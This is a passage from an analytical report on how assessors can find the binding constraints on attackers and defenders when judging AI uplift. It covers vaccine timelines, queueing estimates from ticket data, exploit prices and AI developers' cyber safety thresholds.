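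### Vaccines after the design stage

COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest case of a defender limited by the stages after design. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. The United States authorised that vaccine on 18 December, 11 months after the genome came out. Britain had already authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. *What will it take?* (2022), from the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), puts the time from genome to first authorisation at 326 days. The previous record for a vaccine was four years, according to GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders.

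Design took two of Moderna's 342 days, or 0.6%. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, while halving the time for everything else would have saved 170. The Asian Development Bank notes that the world had confirmed 68 million cases and 1.5 million deaths by the time the first people received their doses.

Design sometimes takes much longer. Nobody has an effective HIV vaccine after four decades of work, so better design tools could help a great deal there. AI can also help after the design stage, for example by picking candidates that are less likely to fail or by preparing documents for regulators. But it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and a trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease has to run until enough people have been exposed.

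CEPI's goal is to cut the time from sequencing a new pathogen to the first available vaccine to 100 days. Saving 226 days would require changing almost every step except vaccine design. Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* explains that developers would have to plan laboratory tests, human trials and regulatory review to fit together much more efficiently, and prepare "prototype vaccines" for known pathogens in different virus families. When a new virus appeared, they would adapt a product they already knew how to make and test.

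According to Global Cause, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that having COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days would have saved another 8 million lives and avoided $14.3 trillion in economic damage. But the first available doses protect very few people. Short supply led to unequal access during the pandemic, and CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* says only that the period of scarcity could be much shorter.

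In 2026, these preparations were tested by an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus for which a licensed vaccine exists. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine material for initial trials in 14 days, and two candidates were in those trials within 11 weeks.

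After 100 days there was still no approved vaccine. The first vaccine designed for this virus entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, 199 days after the country declared the outbreak. By then the authorities had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, warned in August that late-stage trials faced delays without more money, and appealed for $128 million in emergency funding for their own organisation. They added that case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, a problem that neither money for trials nor a better vaccine design would solve.

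The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) has since announced a British programme for AI in biological defence, with up to £300 million from the government and companies. Judging by the Bundibugyo outbreak, if most of that money went into designing countermeasures, it would shorten a stage that is already fast.

### Whether to identify dangerous viruses in advance

Some scientists want to find the animal viruses that could cause a pandemic before they infect people. The best-known plan is the Global Virome Project, an international proposal to catalogue unknown viruses. Others think a list of such viruses would help attackers more than defenders. An AI model that could predict which viruses are dangerous would raise the same dispute.

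Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later co-founded SecureBio, argued against identification in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. He said an attacker has to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and obtain an infectious sample. As far as he knew, nobody yet had access to a credible weapon of this kind, but thousands of people were likely to gain access in the near future. He said successful prediction would increase proliferation "at least a hundred-fold". In the terms used for software, Esvelt thinks knowledge is the attackers' binding constraint and that virus prediction would remove it.

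He also thinks defenders would gain little, because a vaccine would come too late. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he pointed out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A deliberate release could spread faster, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day goal would arrive after most of the damage was done.

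Supporters of virus discovery point out that these viruses already exist and can infect people whether or not anyone has studied them. If scientists know which viruses are dangerous and which animals carry them, health agencies can watch the right places, laboratories can prepare tests, and vaccine developers can start years earlier. Gavi calls the next pandemic "an evolutionary certainty", while a deliberate one is only a possibility. Supporters can also point to the COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time partly because of earlier research on other coronaviruses, according to GloPID-R.

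That example supports a narrower kind of research than virus discovery, because the most useful earlier work was on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had already caused deadly outbreaks in people. Developers can build prototype vaccines for a virus family from known members like these, without a public list of which unknown members could start a pandemic. Knowing the exact virus also doesn't guarantee a vaccine. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and 19 years later there was still no approved vaccine against it. A supporter of virus discovery could fairly answer that this was a failure to pay for the later stages, but it still fits Esvelt's view that those stages are the bottleneck for defenders.

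His estimate of the danger is harder to check. The hundredfold increase depends on many people being able to do the laboratory work, and most of the novices in the 2025 trial couldn't. But *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a later paper by Esvelt, is about tens of thousands of skilled people, whom Hong and colleagues deliberately left out.

A small change in the probability of a deliberate pandemic could decide whether virus discovery does more good than harm. Suppose natural pandemics kill 500,000 people a year on average over the long run, and virus discovery would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 50,000 a year. If a deliberate pandemic would kill 20 million, discovery would do more harm than good once it raised the yearly chance of one by more than 0.25 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small. Publication is also irreversible, whereas scientists who withhold a virus's identity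 can still publish it later. This favours keeping specific predictions secret while work on virus families, tests and vaccine factories goes ahead.

### What carries over from computer security

The bottleneck argument's main claim also holds in biology, perhaps more strongly. A better design tool hardly speeds up a defender who is waiting for trials, much as a better tool for finding software flaws hardly helps a hospital that can't install its patches. Constraints also shift in a similar way, because as models stop giving novices wrong advice, a lack of manual skill becomes a larger part of what holds novices back.

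Backlogs matter less for attackers who need to succeed only once. An uplift of 1.4 would be minor for a ransomware gang, but it could be serious if thousands of people received it and one success could kill millions.

The convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a software flaw doesn't work well for biological threats. If a scientist finds a dangerous virus, nobody they warn could protect the public within 90 days, because the fastest vaccine ever developed took 326 days. Early access to AI models would likewise have to last much longer to give vaccine developers a useful lead.

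Attackers also learn more slowly in biology. The PaperCut attacker's AI agents could repair a failed attack as they went, but growing cells takes days, and a mistake may not show until the end. Automated laboratories might reduce the labour, but the cells would still need time to grow.

Biology also has a counterpart to memory protection in software. Good masks and clean indoor air can reduce the spread of many airborne viruses at once, including unidentified ones. Esvelt wants to delay misuse while building systems that reliably detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections. Such measures don't have to wait for a new vaccine to be designed and tested during an outbreak, but someone still has to make the equipment, install it and persuade people to use it.

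## How an assessor can find each side's binding constraint

A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws, but to predict the model's uplift, an assessor also has to find out what limits its users. Evidence can come from records of where work piles up, experiments that add capacity at one stage, trials that measure uplift at each stage, prices, and expert estimates. Most of this evidence is easier to get from defenders, who keep records and may agree to join experiments, than from attackers.

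### Records of where work piles up

Many organisations log when a problem enters and leaves their systems. If they also log when it moves between stages, an assessor can work out how fast the backlog before each stage grows.

An assessor can find a side's bottleneck by looking for the last stage with a growing backlog. A backlog keeps growing in front of a stage only if that stage is slower than every stage before it, so the last such stage is the slowest in the chain. The fastest-growing backlog may be in front of a different stage. When the hospital and its suppliers in the worked example got a better flaw finder, backlogs grew in front of confirming, fixing and installing. Unconfirmed findings piled up fastest, but installing was the last of the three stages and was the bottleneck. If no backlog is growing, the limit is at the start of the chain, and the organisation could fix more flaws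 if it knew about them.

This rule fails when work waits somewhere that nobody counts. In November 2026 Anthropic was still holding confirmed flaws that it hadn't reported, so they didn't appear in any maintainer's backlog. Organisations can also shorten a queue by letting less into it. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws, into public and private programmes. The flood suggests that GitHub's capacity to check reports was scarce. A shorter queue after the split wouldn't show that GitHub had become faster at checking them.

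### Estimating staff and capacity from ticket dates

Outsiders rarely know how many people repair an organisation's systems or how much work they can handle. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) tries to infer both using only the opening and closing dates of tickets, each of which records one problem that somebody has to deal with.

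The number of open tickets depends on how many people share the work. For example, two teams might each receive five tickets a day and be able to close ten. A team of one person who needs a tenth of a day per ticket will have about one ticket open on average, while a team of 100 people who each need ten days per ticket will have about 50.

The method has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the number of open tickets over time. If N(t) is the number open at time t, V(t) the number that arrive and C(t) the number that staff close before the next count, then N(t+1) = max(0, N(t) + V(t) − C(t)).
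2. Work out the share of time the organisation spent with each number of open tickets. Fit several bell curves to the result, and use them to divide the years into periods in which the backlog behaved in a steady way.
3. For each period, simulate a team of m people who can together close b tickets a day, with each person handling one ticket at a time. Draw the gaps between new tickets, and the time each ticket takes, from the real data.
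4. Try many combinations of m and b, and keep the one whose simulated backlog looks most like the real one.

Etcibasi and colleagues measure the mismatch with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(n) × log(P(n) / Q(n))

Here P(n) is the real share of time with n tickets open, Q(n) is the simulated share, and the sum runs over every value of n. D is zero if the two match exactly. If an organisation really had 100 tickets open half the time and 200 the other half, but the simulation had 100 open 80% of the time and 200 open 20% of the time, D would be about 0.22.

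They applied the method to more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and to several years of tickets from a large logistics firm. They inferred that 221 to 250 people were fixing flaws in the open-source projects at any one time, but only the firm had staffing records to compare such an estimate with.

| Period | Staff recorded | Staff inferred | Jobs a day recorded | Jobs a day inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
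| January to October 2019 | 119.72 | 129 (8% too high) | 33.10 | 33.7 (2% too high) |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 105.99 | 107 (1% too high) | 23.61 | 32.9 (39% too high) |
| April 2020 to February 2025 | 103.48 | 107 (3% too high) | 15.41 | 13.9 (10% too low) |

The model inferred 107 staff when the firm recorded 106, but for the same months it overestimated repair capacity by 39%, and capacity matters more for finding a bottleneck. The paper reports accuracy of 91 to 96% and staff estimates within 5% in every period, but in 2019 the staff estimate was off by more than 5%. Staff numbers were also easy to estimate, because they changed so little that guessing 110 every time would have been within about 8%. The backlogs matched closely over all the periods together, with D at only 0.054, but a close match doesn't guarantee the right answer.

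A bigger difficulty is that the recorded jobs per day appear to be averages of the work the staff completed, and people can't close more tickets than they receive. Between 2019 and the last period, completed jobs per day fell by more than half, but the usual number of open tickets also fell by half, from about 200 to about 100. Dividing open tickets by jobs per day gives the average time a ticket stayed open, about 6.0 days at first and 6.5 days later. The staff had probably not become much slower, and most of the drop came from having fewer tickets. In the last period, there were about as many staff as open tickets, so by the model's rule of one ticket per person, hardly any ticket was waiting for someone to become free. These records therefore don't show how much more work the staff could have handled.

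Many of the tickets had nothing to do with vulnerabilities. One spike came from people who needed recovery keys for their encrypted disks, and another from the rush to work from home in early 2020. The researchers dropped tickets that nobody had resolved, which removes some of the slowest cases. They also left out a surge in 2025, when open tickets climbed towards 500 after the firm introduced detection software that raises more alerts. In the open-source data, a flaw counts as fixed once its source code changes, even if no user has installed the fix.

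The method treats all the work as one stage, so it could show that an organisation is slow without showing which stage is slow. An assessor could apply it to each stage separately if the organisation recorded the dates on which staff confirmed a flaw, received a patch and restarted the machine. Even then, the dates wouldn't separate the hours someone spent on a repair from the days it waited for approval.

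### Adding capacity at one stage

An assessor gets the most direct evidence by adding capacity at one stage and counting how much more finished work comes out. Project Glasswing was an accidental experiment of this kind because Anthropic added a great many findings at the start of other people's chains of work. A planned experiment would change less at once and keep a comparison group.

For example, a health authority with 40 hospitals could randomly split them into four groups of ten. Hospitals in the first group would get an extra technician each, those in the second would get one more night a week when technicians may restart machines, those in the third would get both, and those in the fourth would get neither. If extra technicians raise the number of installed fixes with or without the extra night, technicians' time is the bottleneck. If neither change helps alone but the two together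 do, both constraints are binding at once, which testing one change at a time would miss.

The authority should run the experiment for several months. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw completely, so a one-month trial might show no effect even if the change works. The authority also has to check where the extra capacity goes, since a busy hospital may put its new technician on the help desk.

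Nobody can responsibly give a criminal gang an extra exploit writer to see whether its attacks increase, but police and companies sometimes remove capacity, as brand owners did when they complained to spammers' banks. Removing capacity gives weaker evidence than adding it, because removing enough of anything essential will reduce output. For example, the gang described earlier finds 30 flaws a month but can cash out only four attacks. If police took away 28 of those flaws, its attacks would fall from four to two, and an assessor might wrongly conclude that flaws had been its bottleneck. A small removal that leaves output unchanged is more informative, because it shows that the gang had capacity to spare at that stage.

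### Trials that measure uplift stage by stage

In a randomised trial, some people work with AI and others without it, and the assessor compares their success or speed. Measuring each stage separately lets the assessor estimate the factor by which AI multiplies capacity at that stage. The laboratory trial with 153 novices did roughly this, since it also recorded how far participants got before they failed.

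Later stages are hard to measure because so few people reach them. If half the participants succeed at each stage, only about six in a hundred reach the fifth. The assessor can avoid this by giving everyone a finished input at the start of each stage, such as a confirmed flaw for participants who must write a patch. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because someone who had found the flaw would already understand it.

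Detecting a small uplift takes a very large trial. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 90 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, and nearly 1,600 in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. The smaller rise could still matter if thousands of people used the model.

Even a perfect trial doesn't identify the bottleneck, because the assessor also needs to know how much each gang can do at every stage today. Volunteers are also given their equipment and materials, as the novices were, so a stage can look easy in a trial when its inputs are hard to get.

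Trials also go out of date quickly. Assessors could keep up by repeating only the stages at which people using the previous model failed, because a better model could help most there.

### Prices

Attackers sell one another exploits, stolen passwords and access to networks, and companies pay for reports of flaws in their own products. If the price of one of these rises, buyers may be short of it, so an assessor can look for the stage of attack or defence whose product has become more expensive.

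An assessor can compare the prices of neighbouring products. If an unproven flaw sells for $5,000 and a working exploit for it sells for $50,000, buyers are paying $45,000 to have the flaw turned into an exploit. If AI then makes flaws so plentiful that their price drops to $1,000 but exploits still sell for $50,000, a shortage of flaws wasn't limiting the supply of exploits.

Real price data is too poor for much of this. Most public figures are the maximum a broker says it will pay. Crowdfense, a firm that buys exploits, offered up to $3 million in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The top offer was for a method that takes over a phone through a text message without the owner tapping anything. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered $20 million, far above its competitors' published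 offers. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero's chief executive thought the competitors were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed. All of these offers also date from before the 2026 surge, so they can't show how AI has affected prices.

An unsigned website, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), ranks evidence of exploit prices by reliability. Leaked invoices and government disclosures are near the top, brokers' offers are much lower, and asking prices on criminal forums are lower still. One of the better-supported figures is $900,000 for unlocking the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Some of the best-documented payments, such as Mexico's total of $61 million to the spyware company NSO, are hard to use because they cover far more than one exploit.

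Prices can also rise because the product has become harder to make. In late 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for reports of flaws to $2 million, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million, as Truță (2025) explains in *Want to Make $2 Million Overnight?*. Apple's stated reason, according to iClarified's *Apple Doubles Top Security Bounty to $2 Million to Combat Mercenary Spyware*, was that new protections in the iPhone 17 had made such flaws harder to find and use. The higher reward is a sign that attacks on iPhones are scarce, but not that fewer researchers are looking for them or that attackers elsewhere lack exploits.

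A falling price can also mislead. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a new kind of exploit, which targets a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about in software that AI models are searching heavily. d'Antoine calls it a "half-day" because buyers must assume that someone else will soon find the flaw. If an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to its owner and lasts ten months, a buyer might pay up to $1 million. If AI cuts its expected life to three months, it is worth $300,000, so its price falls by 70% even though no more exploits are for sale. d'Antoine, whose company works in this trade, expects parts of the market to swing quickly between too much supply and too little. Buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before they pay, which makes prices even less reliable.

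Rewards for reporting flaws give some evidence about what limits defenders. If a company has too many reports and too few people to check them, it should pay less for ordinary reports and more for exceptional ones. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward, reserved for exceptional critical findings, to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). This increase and GitHub's decision to divide its programme both fit a shortage of people to check reports. But a company that has become more worried about its security would also raise its top reward.

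### Expert estimates

When there are no records and no experiment is possible, an assessor has to ask people who know the work. Google DeepMind's survey of security experts, for example, estimated the cost of each phase of thirteen attacks. When an attacker can't buy more of what it lacks, it would be better to ask about completed attacks instead of cost: "If this gang had one more exploit writer next month, how many more attacks would it complete?"

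*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, presents models of nine kinds of attack, chosen with the help of four cybersecurity experts. Each model breaks an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, based on past cases, threat reports and expert review. They expressed this estimate as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which, for example, the chance of stealing data depends on the chance of getting into the target's computer network.

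The researchers then chose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do and estimated how a change in those indicators would change each part of the model. For one of the nine scenarios, nine experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, in which people usually give estimates independently, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers experimented with using language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

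With a model like this, an assessor can find bottlenecks by changing one stage at a time. If the assessor assumes one step is certain to succeed and recalculates the risk, the change shows how much that step was limiting the attack. The link from test results to risk is also explicit, so critics can dispute a particular number. If the assessor reported only a benchmark score, critics would have to guess how it led to the conclusion.

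The numbers still depend heavily on judgement. A reviewer can spot an absurd estimate but will probably miss twenty reasonable-looking ones that are all a little too high. Language models trained on much the same text may well share the same errors. It would help to include some questions with known answers, such as how many fixes a particular hospital installed last month, and give more weight to the estimators who get them right. These models also cover only the attackers' uplift, so comparing the two sides would require a second set for defenders.

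### Hidden attackers, different actors and moving constraints

Investigators learn most about attackers who make mistakes. The PaperCut attacker, for example, left enough traces for GreyNoise to follow the work over several days. A more careful group might have different limits that nobody would have a record of. Seized computers and leaked messages have the same bias, so even when several kinds of evidence point to the same bottleneck, they may all describe only careless attackers.

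A new capability can increase attacks even if it relieves the bottleneck of only a few actors, so those actors are worth looking for. In a group of ten gangs like those in the worked example, eight might be short of money launderers and complete four attacks a month each, while the other two are short of flaws and complete two each. A model that finds five times as many flaws would raise the group's total from 36 attacks a month to 42. An assessor who studied only the typical gang would predict no increase.

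Constraints also move. In the PHP case, the bottleneck moved twice in less than three months. An assessment therefore needs a date and a list of events that would make it invalid, most obviously the release of a model that can do the work of the binding stage. The assessor should also estimate the capacity of the stage that would bind next.

Organisations may misreport their own constraints, sometimes without meaning to. A security manager who wants to hire has a reason to report a staff shortage, and one whose executives refuse to interrupt services may not want to name them as the problem. Security companies tend to find shortages that their products relieve. Deadlines for resolving tickets can also distort the records. At the logistics firm, resolution times clustered around seven days, which Etcibasi and colleagues attribute to one-week targets. To meet a deadline, some staff may close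 a ticket whether or not the repair worked.

A small physical check is often more useful than another interview. Suppose a hospital reports installing 15 fixes a month, but an assessor tests 100 machines with closed tickets and finds that 20 still have the flaw. The hospital is then installing about 12 fixes a month.

### How safety frameworks word their cyber thresholds

AI developers publish frameworks that set out the capabilities at which they will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected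 critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

That version dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise the framework to reflect more capable models, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. The 2025 thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

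The High threshold doesn't specify whose bottlenecks count. A model that automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities reaches it, even though a gang short of money launderers would gain nothing. This is sensible caution for a safeguard, since some attackers will be short of whatever the model supplies, but it means that "High" doesn't measure uplift.

A critique published on an online forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the threshold vague and objects that AI could make human attackers far more productive before it automates anything. But the word "including" before the threshold's two examples leaves room for that case. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also gives a plainer version, in which meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions is enough to meet the threshold. That version lists only skills, though, so an evaluator could apply it without asking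 what limits attackers.

Under the 17 April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't include cost, even though Google DeepMind's own research ranked the phases of an attack by cost. Expected harm is in some ways the better measure, because it depends on whether attackers can complete the whole attack chain and on how well defenders respond. But it is much harder to estimate, and the framework doesn't specify how large the additional harm has to be.

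Neither framework has an equivalent test for defenders' bottlenecks. OpenAI's cyber category covers skills for both defence and attack, and one of its guidelines is to contribute to better tools for defence, but both of its thresholds concern attacks only. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discusses defenders' long-standing problems, including underfunded maintenance, but has no bearing on the thresholds. Google's framework recommends a fairly modest level of protection against theft for models at its cyber threshold, partly because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense". Whether that potential is real depends on what limits defenders, which the framework doesn't test. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum has a similar gap, since it advises companies to identify key bottlenecks in *offensive* operations where AI could help.

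There is good reason to keep benefits to defenders out of the thresholds. A company that could use them to offset harm from attackers would have a motive to exaggerate them, and benefits to a software vendor don't compensate a hospital that somebody breaks into. But a developer also needs to know whether the model removes bottlenecks to *repairing* software, and for whom, so that it can decide who gets the model first, how long their head start should last and what help to provide with it. It could publish the answer next to the threshold result without using one to offset the other.

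### An example assessment

Suppose a new model finds five times as many unknown flaws in source code as existing tools do, and an assessor has to predict its effects in December 2026. The table assesses five kinds of actor, using the evidence described so far. Uplift means more completed attacks for the gangs, more released fixes for the maintainer and the browser maker, and more installed fixes for the hospital. The uplift figures are judgements, not measurements.

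| Actor | Binding constraint | Evidence | Does better flaw-finding relieve it? | Next constraint | Expected uplift | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang that uses published flaws | Labour to build attacks and work through networks | Attackers leave most published flaws unused; the PaperCut attacker entered far more networks than it fully controlled | Hardly | Collecting and laundering money | 1.0 to 1.1 | Medium |
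| Gang that depends on secret flaws | Flaws, or people to write exploits | More than half of the flaws tied to ransomware in 2025 first came to light as zero-days | Yes, if flaws are the shortage | Exploit writing, then labour after the break-in | About 1.6 | Low |
| Volunteer maintainer | Time to check reports and patches | Anthropic's reports rose sixfold while weekly patches hardly changed | No, and bad reports take up time | Users who install fixes late | 0.8 to 1.1 | Medium to high |
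| Browser maker with automatic updates | Probably engineers' time to fix and test | Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a month, with more than 100 people contributing and long working days | Partly, if the findings are easier to confirm | Testing before release | 1 to 2 | Low |
| Hospital | Permission and time to interrupt services | The share of identified risks that healthcare providers dealt with fell from 23.3% to 6.4% | No | Slow suppliers and devices without a fix | 1.0 | Medium |

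The figure of 1.6 for the second gang is an average over two possibilities. If the assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that the gang is short of flaws, and that in that case it would gain as much as the gang in the worked example, the expected uplift is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. Any particular gang would probably get either much more uplift than that or none. The assessor should report both possibilities along with the average.

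The maintainer's uplift could be below 1 because every report takes time to read. Say she has ten hours a week, spends half an hour rejecting each bad report, and needs two hours to review and release each fix. With four bad reports a week, she has eight hours left and releases four fixes. With 20 bad reports, rejecting them all would take all ten hours. In practice she would start ignoring some, so the loss would be smaller.

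Mozilla's entry would have been very different at the start of the year, when a shortage of known bugs was limiting the company. After such a large increase in fixes, the next improvement in finding bugs may help much less. The entry's confidence is low because the evidence for a new bottleneck is thin.

A test of finding unknown flaws also measures the wrong skill for a gang that uses published ones. Kelli Vanderlee of Google's threat intelligence group told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare product versions and study patches than to look for new zero-days. A model could get much better at building attacks from patches without scoring any higher at finding unknown flaws. The assessor should therefore also test how well the model turns patches into working attacks and how well it does the work that follows a break-in, before reporting that it adds little to this kind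 of crime.

An assessor can also draw a testable prediction from each row. If the maintainer is short of time, paying someone to check her reports should increase the number of fixes she releases, while sending her more reports should not. If the first gang is short of labour, it should exploit more flaws as agents get cheaper and better, even in months when the number of published flaws stays the same. The prediction about the hospital is the easiest to test, because the hospital could lengthen its maintenance nights for three months and count the machines that have the fix.
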